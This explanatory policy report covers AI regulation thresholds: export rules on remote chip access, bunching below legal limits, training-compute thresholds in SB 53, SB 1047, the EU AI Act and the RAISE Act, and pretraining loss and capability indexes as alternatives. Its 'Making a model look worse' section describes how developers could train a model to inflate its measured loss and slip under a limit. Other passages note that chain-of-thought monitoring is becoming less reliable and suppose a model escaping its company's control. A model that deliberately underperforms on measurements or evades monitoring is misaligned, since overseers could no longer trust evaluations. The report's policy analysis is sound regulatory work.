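A limit on exported chips does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, therefore requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also restores licence requirements for many countries and adds them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

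"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 758 H200s. At their rated speed, these chips would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's training-compute threshold, and longer in practice.

Counting the total deals with the problem that clusters caused in the 1990s, and some treaty drafts would cap computing clusters on a similar principle. The rule also counts linked data centres that work as a unit as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. But a customer might still rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators. Training one model across them would be slow, but answering users' questions would be easy to divide among them.

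The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. Whether it applies therefore depends on the system's purpose as well as the number, and an inspector would have to find out both what a customer is running on the chips and how many it has rented.

### Is building to the limit wrong?

When Nvidia introduced the A800, it said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that users could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. This is a good argument. The government chose the limit, published it and attached penalties to exceeding it, so a company that deliberately designs a chip to fall just below it is complying with the rule rather than evading it. CSET likewise describes the chips as "legally developed".

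If staying just below the limit counts as misconduct, nobody can know how far below is far enough, and the number has become a standard. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, came close to this position in December 2023, when she warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work, she would control it the next day, even though a chip takes far longer than that to design. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, argued that it was "a disservice to our country" for American companies to give up the Chinese market, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him. His argument is against strict limits in general and would apply equally to a chip above the line.

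The speeding comparison has a weakness, however, because a driver who slows from 80 to 64 has given up most of the extra danger that the limit was meant to prevent. Nvidia lowered the A800's interconnect speed by a third but did not change its computing speed. Nvidia complied with the rule but also gamed its threshold, and the sensible response is to correct the rule for future sales rather than punish the company. The H20 is a harder case, because Nvidia gave up 85 percent of the H100's computing speed. Whether the H20 kept "most of what the line was meant to restrict" depends on whether the line was meant to restrict training models or running them, and the 2023 limits did not measure how well a chip runs them.

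In 2023, Bureau of Industry and Security officials rejected a call for longer notice, saying that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. As a compromise, the government could change the thresholds quickly but state in advance which capabilities it is worried about, so that chipmakers could at least predict which redesigns would soon be restricted.

### Bunching

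Outsiders usually cannot see why a company chose a particular design, but if many companies respond to a legal threshold, the effect shows up in the distribution of their products. More products fall just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would predict, a pattern economists call bunching. For example, many drones weigh 249 grams because several countries impose registration or other requirements at 250 grams.

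*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used French labour law to measure the effect. A firm that reached 50 workers had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and take on several other duties. The paper used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and concentrated on roughly 200,000 in manufacturing.

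Firm sizes normally follow a power law, so the number of firms falls by a constant proportion each time size doubles. If doubling the size cuts the number of firms to a quarter, there should be about 4 percent fewer firms with 50 workers than with 49. In France the number instead fell sharply at 50. There were more firms than expected from about 46 workers up to that threshold, and fewer than expected above it. The United States had no such bulge just below 50.

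The shape of the graph also helped the researchers estimate what the duties cost. If firms had faced only a one-off cost at 50 workers, the line would have shown a bulge and a valley, then returned to its original path. The French line resumed at a lower level, which suggests a continuing cost for each worker. Garicano and colleagues estimated that this cost was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In their main case, the rules cost France 3.4 percent of GDP, mostly because of unemployment and because productive firms stayed too small. That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that French wages could not fall much. With fully flexible wages, it drops to 1.3 percent.

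To apply the test to chips, a regulator would count the chips in each range of TPP, ignore those near the limit, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. Suppose the curve predicts ten chips between 4,600 and 4,800 and nine between 4,800 and 5,000, but the regulator finds 17 and two. The seven extra chips below the limit match the seven missing above it, which suggests that makers reduced the TPP of those chips to avoid the rule. The regulator could also compare these counts with those for chips from before the rule, or for chips sold only in countries it does not affect. This would help rule out a coincidence, such as a popular manufacturing size that happens to produce a TPP of 4,700.

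Bunching can't show whether a company changed its product or only its paperwork. A French firm with 49 workers on its tax return may really have 49, or it may have miscounted. Imprecise records can also hide bunching. In the researchers' model, a large enough measurement error made it almost invisible even though the law's effect was the same.

The biggest obstacle for AI hardware is that a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, which leaves too few cases to form a smooth curve for comparison. Limits on training compute have the same problem, because the largest AI models also come from a few companies. A regulator therefore has to examine individual products. The H20 was 1 percent below a limit published before its launch, used a large piece of silicon with much of it switched off, and was made for the one large market where the limit mattered. The MI325X was equally close to its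 limit, but it had been on sale before the limit existed. Only the H20 is evidence that a chip was designed to fit under a limit, but a count of chips just below a threshold would have treated the two alike.

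## Setting a training-compute threshold for AI models

Chipmakers publish their products' specifications, so anyone can compare a chip with an export limit. A training-compute threshold is harder to check from outside, because AI companies rarely reveal how much compute they used to train a model.

European law uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, while most American laws and proposals use 10^26, ten times as many. The laws and proposals also differ in which operations they count and what happens when a model exceeds the threshold.

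| Law or proposal | Threshold in operations | What counts | Cost or revenue condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Computing used to train the model | None | Reports to the federal government |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | 10^26, or enough to expect the performance of a 10^26 model from 2024 | Computing used to train the model | None | Safety plan and ability to shut the model down |
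| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 10^26 | Computing used to train the model, with a separate test for fine-tuning | Training cost above $100 million | As above, plus audits and no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All training, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | None | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
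| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports, plus a safety framework for large companies |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Computing used to train the model | Revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and incident reports |

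*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

In Europe, training a model with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest by arguing that the model exceptionally poses none. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. SB 53 has no such alternative to its compute threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a "frontier model" in California, however capable it is.

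Executive Order 14110 defined the models it covered in two ways. The first definition described a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The second was the number in the table, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. Companies could apply the number without judging how dangerous their own models were. The lower limit for biological models made sense because these models are usually much smaller than language models and their subject is closer to one of the feared harms. The order also required reports on any computing cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

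A Biden administration export rule from January 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which closed models' weights needed a licence, but days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule. The European Commission uses 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all, a status that brings lighter duties.

### How SB 1047 changed

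The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 included a performance test to allow for better training methods, but developers would have struggled to apply it. No publicly known model had used 10^26 operations when the Senate voted, so there was no agreed example of how well such a model performed. The bill also did not name the benchmarks. A developer in 2027 would have had to compare its planned model with three-year-old models on tests that had probably become too easy.

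After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and added the $100 million cost condition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the cost condition made no immediate difference, because a 10^26 training run already cost more than that. A rough calculation shows how falling prices would have changed this later. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its rated speed. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $140 million and the bill covers the model. Below about $1.42 per chip-hour, the run costs less than $100 million and the model is exempt. Chips that do more work per dollar would have the same effect.

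Under California's *SB 1047*, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he thought its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommended that policymakers be able to change a threshold's measure as well as its value. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, kept the 10^26 figure but dropped the condition about a model's cost and used revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties.

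SB 53 also became narrower on its way through the legislature. According to the California State Assembly (2025), legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

The first version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed had a $100 million cost condition, like the one in the final SB 1047. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53.

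### Estimating training compute

A developer can count operations from its own records. It can also estimate the total in advance from the number of parameters in the model (N) and the number of tokens it will train on (D):

C = 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter after an error takes about four more. The essay *Scaling laws as governance clocks* gives the same approximation in its account of 2020 research on scaling.

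Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the European threshold but well below California's.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the European threshold. Using the full parameter count by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

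The formula covers only pretraining, so a developer has to add the later stages separately. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts both stages, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model above the law's threshold, though a definition limited to pretraining would not cover it.

The AI Act's preamble also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention. If a model with 400 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens to train another model, it uses about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) operations, or 4 × 10^24. The multiplier is 2 here because generating text does not involve adjusting the model's parameters. In Europe, this would use up 40 percent of the new model's threshold before its own training began.

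### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare models from different years even if those models were never run on the same benchmarks. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations today. After t years, it takes:

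10^26 ÷ 6^t

The compute needed falls to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two, dropping below the European threshold after about 15 months. Even if chip prices stay at the level used above, the cost of the training run falls from $140 million to about $4 million in two years.

The sixfold figure is an estimate, and companies don't all improve at the same speed, since they keep many methods secret. But a slower rate would not change the conclusion much. If the requirement fell threefold a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years.

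A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, as more developers become able to afford large training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

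By April 2026, experts and national governments had urged the European Commission to update its training-compute threshold, which dates from 2023, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. That month, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the threshold.

The compute threshold should fall as algorithms improve if the law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability, but it should rise with the largest training runs if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models. Kumar and Manning tested a relative threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. They expected it to cover only 14 to 16 models a year, though like other relative thresholds, it would stop covering older models that could still be dangerous.

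### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan revealed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" and reports a later clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

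Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, although some were among the most capable in the world. They may still exceed the European threshold. For example, 5 × 10^25 training operations is five times the European threshold but half of California's.

SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. Another participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it seems to consider itself covered.

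The disclosure also weakens the argument that compute is easy to verify. Outside researchers had overestimated the training compute of some of the best-known models until the developer corrected them. A regulator can verify compute only with access to the records of the developer or its cloud provider. Neither the C = 6ND formula nor public information about data centres is a good substitute for those records.

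### Duties of developers and duties for each model

SB 53's duties depend on both the type of model and the type of company. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich company from avoiding this category by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

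| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a review every year |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | For each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Add risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | For each such model |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Normally every three months |
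| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | For each incident, normally within 15 days |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Continuously |

The National Law Review calls the second group's obligations the law's "most demanding", but the California State Assembly stresses that the law does not prescribe particular safety standards. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The California Legislature also set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large frontier developers.

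The safety framework and the whistleblower rule apply to the whole company, while the transparency report is due for each model. But even the company-wide duties concern the company's frontier models, because the safety framework has to cover only those models and the law defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in terms of them.

Suppose a large company has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then releases five more efficient models, each trained with fewer than 10^26. The company would still be a frontier developer, because the words "has trained" have no time limit, and it would have to keep its safety framework. But it would not have to publish a transparency report for any of the five newer models, even if they outperformed the first. If one of the five escaped the company's control, the company would probably not have to report the incident. Over time, fewer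 of its current products would be subject to the law.

California could fix this with a fairly small amendment requiring a large frontier developer to treat any new model as a frontier model if it performs about as well as one the company has already reported on. The company would only have to compare its own models, whereas the 2024 draft of SB 1047 created the problem of finding out how well someone else's model performed. But the amendment would not cover a company that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations.

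The revenue condition also leaves a gap. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product has little or no revenue. It could train a model as large as any of its competitors' and still have only the lighter duties, with no civil penalty for ignoring them. Revenue is a much better measure of whether a company can afford to comply than of how dangerous its work is.

### Reused models and longer answers

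The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to stop just short of it. A developer who trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations uses 1 percent less compute than California's threshold of 10^26 and loses almost none of the model's ability. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but a model designed to stay below the threshold would have the same legal status as Anthropic's.

Developers can also get more ability from the same amount of training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building highly capable models below a threshold. In the first three, a developer fine-tunes an existing model, reuses parts of one, or expands a small trained model into a larger one. If the law counts only the new training, the total leaves out the compute used to train the earlier model.

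SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the original training run along with later changes. But the law is less clear when two companies are involved. If one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the combined total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the new version may well be a frontier model. Yet the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing "the person has used", and neither company has used 10^26. Read literally, the statute would then cover the model but give no one any duties.

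Distillation causes a similar problem, because SB 53 does not clearly count the stronger model's compute when that model supplies the training examples. The AI Act would count the compute used to generate the examples, but apparently not the compute used to train the model that generated them. New York's original distillation clause addressed the problem more directly by covering the new model because its abilities came from the stronger one.

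The fourth technique needs no additional training. The developer uses more computing when running the finished model (inference), for example by having it try many answers to each question and choosing the best. Ansari suggests that with enough inference computing, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24. These figures are illustrative, and the actual reduction will vary by task, but none of the thresholds Ansari reviews counts inference.

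Adding inference to the training total would not solve this. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so an answer that took a million tokens of reasoning would need only 1.4 × 10^17. Reaching 10^25 would take about 70 million such answers. The total would mostly reflect how many people used the model, so a popular but weak chatbot could pass the threshold while a dangerous model with one user stayed far below it. A better solution is to test the model with as much computing as a determined user could afford.

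### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds remain attractive despite these gaps because they make it easy to rule out nearly everyone. Running 10,000 H100 chips for a month, at 40 percent of their rated speed, produces about 10^25 operations. A university with 500 such chips can calculate that it could not reach the European threshold in a year, and a company with 100,000 can calculate that a month of training could take it past California's. They can do this before training a model and without hiring anyone to test it.

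Compute is also a better measure for a threshold than either parameter count or training data, the two numbers in the formula. A limit on parameters would miss a smaller model trained on much more data, and a limit on training data would miss a larger model trained on less. For example, 10^26 operations are enough to train one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or half as many parameters on twice as many tokens. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reports that, of the three measures, compute generally correlates most closely with performance, and that it is hard to manipulate.

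Under SB 53, when California's Department of Technology recommends updates to definitions, it must aim for ones that developers can apply early, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets the first two aims better than any test of the finished model could. It would meet the third if developers had to keep records of their training runs and show them to the state.

Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter. A threshold used this way can be over-inclusive, because the developer of a harmless model fills in a form and the regulator takes no further action. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since nobody then examines it. The Claude disclosure is a serious objection to 10^26 even as a first filter, because a first filter is supposed to catch models at the frontier.

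Lowering the threshold is reasonable if crossing it has few consequences. A regulator could handle notifications for about 300 models, the upper end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25, but could not test them all thoroughly. The law could require notification at 10^25 or lower and reserve expensive duties for models that do well in a first round of tests. The AI Act comes close to this, but its full duties apply above 10^25 unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

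### Covering the company

If compute per model is becoming less informative, a company's total spending may be a better guide. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the prices used earlier, that quarter's spending would pay for about 70 training runs of 10^26 operations, although much of it goes to research and serving customers. A spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would cover Anthropic no matter how efficiently it trained each model.

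Some American proposals already regulate AI developers according to their spending or scale. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes Michigan's HB 4668 as covering anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. The bill has no compute threshold. A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes as companies that do substantial AI research and development in the state and meet certain thresholds of scale.

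Spending is hard to hide from auditors and does not depend on how a company divides its work between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. But a low spending threshold can cover far too many companies. Under a test like Michigan's, a bank that spends $100 million a year on AI and $5 million on a fraud detector might have the same duties as a frontier laboratory. The bill would need to define relevant spending to exclude ordinary business software. A high threshold, such as $1 billion, avoids most of this problem but misses small developers with unusually good methods.

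Because the two tests make different errors, it makes sense to combine them. A law could cover any developer that either trains a model above a compute threshold or spends more than a set amount on developing general-purpose AI. The first test would catch a small company attempting one very large training run, and the second would catch a large company with efficient models. Meeting either test must be enough. If the law required both, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, a company could avoid it by staying below either threshold.

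California may soon rely less on the threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature adopts them, an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would no longer be exempt from every safety rule. But the state would have to define "AI company" and find a way to choose which models to examine first.

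## Choosing a measure closer to capability: pretraining loss and capability indexes

California's compute threshold misses most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because better training methods let the company use fewer operations. Pretraining loss reflects such improvements, as do capability indexes, which are based on the finished model's benchmark results.

### Predicting the next word

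Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word. The researcher does the same for the other words, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. With invented probabilities for two models, the calculation looks like this:

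| Text given | Next word | Weaker model's probability | Negative log | Stronger model's probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average (the loss) | | | 2.00 | | 1.30 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is about 7.4 for the weaker model and 3.7 for the stronger one. The weaker model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely words.

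The test text has to be new to the model, which might otherwise have memorised it. To predict new text well, a model needs to have learned something about the subject. It can guess the next word of a chemistry textbook correctly more often if it knows some chemistry, and the next line of a program if it can follow what the program does. Many words are easy to guess whatever the subject, so a model can learn a good deal without its average loss falling much.

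Real models predict tokens rather than whole words, and their losses are hard to compare when they split text differently. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word into "choc", which it gives a probability of 0.25, and "olate", which it then predicts with near certainty. Its average loss per token is about 0.69, although it predicted the word no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but a regulator would still need every developer to use the same test text.

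### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100 percent, so researchers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones. A capability index connects them through the models that took both. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* name the statistical method as item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a standard version, a model's expected score depends on its ability (C), the benchmark's difficulty (D) and how sharply scores rise with ability (a):

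score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If a is 1, a model two points above the difficulty scores 88 percent.

Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 50 percent on a hard one. The newest model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 88 percent. The newer model is two points above the old one and two points below the newest, so the newest is four points ahead of the old model, although those two never took the same test. In practice, a computer finds the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit a large table of results.

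Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A legal threshold on this scale would be less precise than it looks, as the data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* show. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 146.8, with an uncertainty range of 143.9 to 148.9. The best score rose by about 22 points between May 2024 and November 2025, so that five-point range represents roughly four months of progress at the frontier.

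Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, and gives o3 a score of 149. A law with a limit of 148 would allow o3 under Epoch AI's index but prohibit it under Anthropic's. Lawmakers would have to specify whose index counts and freeze a version of it, since adding benchmarks can change old models' scores. They would also have to specify the reasoning setting. Epoch AI's score for o3 is for the "high" setting, and a developer hoping to stay below a limit would prefer to report a score from a lower setting.

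The harder problem is that an index averages over many abilities, so a model that is unusually good at biology but mediocre at mathematics could have an unremarkable score. Benchmarks also struggle to keep up with the best models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, described the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

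### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for using loss instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5, even though this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. These limits would be voluntary, and no law uses pretraining loss as a threshold.

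Two months earlier, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) had given a reason to worry about pretraining in particular. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. Pachocki reported that better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning, which is one reason this monitoring is becoming less reliable. If so, a fall in pretraining loss is a sign that models are becoming harder to monitor as well as more capable. He also wanted companies' safety commitments to become "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

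Published figures suggest that pretraining loss has recently begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to losses that OpenAI measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A legal limit set 0.05 below the loss of the best current model would take more than two years to reach at the old pace, but less than four months at the new one.

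That estimate rests on only 13 models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape might result from how the measurement was done, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The blogger doubts Ord's explanation but mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

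Pachocki named four difficulties with his own proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- Comparison across labs. Developers use different tokens and test texts, so 0.89 at one company is not 0.89 at another.
- Detachment from actionable evaluations. A loss figure does not tell a regulator whether the model can, for example, break into a bank's computers.
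- Advances outside pretraining. A model can improve a great deal in later training while its pretraining loss stays the same.
- An unknown floor. Some text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

Larsen and his co-authors, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the first difficulty is fairly easy to solve because a third party could build a shared test set. They see the second and fourth as questions about when to slow down, and they think the time has already come. A legislature could not set the second aside so easily, because it would have to justify a particular number to the companies it stopped.

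### A limit that stops the weaker model

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections to a limit based on loss. The most damaging objection concerns reinforcement learning and uses OpenAI's figures. The table takes those losses and the scores on Anthropic's index from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), and adds two hypothetical limits. Lower loss is better, so a loss limit stops any model whose loss is below it.

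| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Loss limit of 0.89 | Index limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. No other limit would have worked much better. Because o1 and GPT-4o have almost the same loss, a limit strict enough to prohibit o1 would probably have prohibited GPT-4o as well. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

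A law concerned with what a model could become might still reasonably have stopped GPT-4.5. It was not a reasoning model, and further reinforcement learning might have turned its stronger base into something better than o3. Allowing o3 is harder to defend, because o3 already had the capability.

Kaplan concludes that loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, but not the most. A law could therefore reasonably use low loss to select models for examination, but exempting a model because its loss is high would be poorly justified.

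In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. The models' scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight scores, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave similarly, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

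Kaplan also objects that a limit could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. The remaining objection, as the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises it, is that developers can change the number through their training choices and the format of the test.

### Making a model look worse

Companies normally want low losses, but a limit would give them a reason to report high ones. Larsen and his co-authors illustrate this with a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every token containing that letter.

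An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a less extreme version would also work. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a probability of 10^−20 to one correct token in every thousand. The negative logarithm of 10^−20 is about 46, so these tokens add about 46 ÷ 1,000, or 0.046, to the average loss. That would raise GPT-4.5's loss from 0.876 to about 0.922, which is above the 0.89 limit. The model would look worse than GPT-4o, even though it predicted 99.9 percent of tokens as well as before.

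Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model briefly to recover abilities the company had hidden. But they doubt that auditors could always say what counts as gaming, because a company might have good technical reasons to change its tokens or to train on something other than next-token prediction. A company could also leave most computer code out of pretraining. If the official test consisted of code, like OpenAI's, the model would stay within the limit and could be taught to program afterwards. A statute would therefore need to say when pretraining ends, or require a new measurement after any later training on large amounts of text.

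Their other main worry is that, under a limit, researchers could accumulate better pretraining methods without using them in a large model. Someone could steal or leak these methods, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended. If pretraining methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a company that waited a year could start its next training run with the equivalent of six times as much computing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also expects companies to use the waiting time to improve their methods.

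Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose restricting capabilities research itself. Each company would log everything it runs on its chips and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. This would slow the build-up of new methods, but it requires a line between capabilities research and other research, which they concede is hard to define crisply.

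Writers at the AI Futures Project would still welcome a loss limit. They think a delay is worth having even if some of the lost progress returns later, and that auditors would probably catch blatant gaming and could then improve the standard. They also think post-training alone might produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, which could then build better systems despite the limit. They consider the proposal incomplete for this reason, but not harmful, because companies that have accepted one limit may accept others. This argument is reasonable for a voluntary standard that companies can revise in a few weeks, but weaker for a statute, since California took ten years to respond to copycat rifles.

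### Loss, index and compute compared

Each measure becomes available at a different time and fails in a different way.

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows it | Before training, as a plan | Before training as a forecast, then by measurement during pretraining | After post-training |
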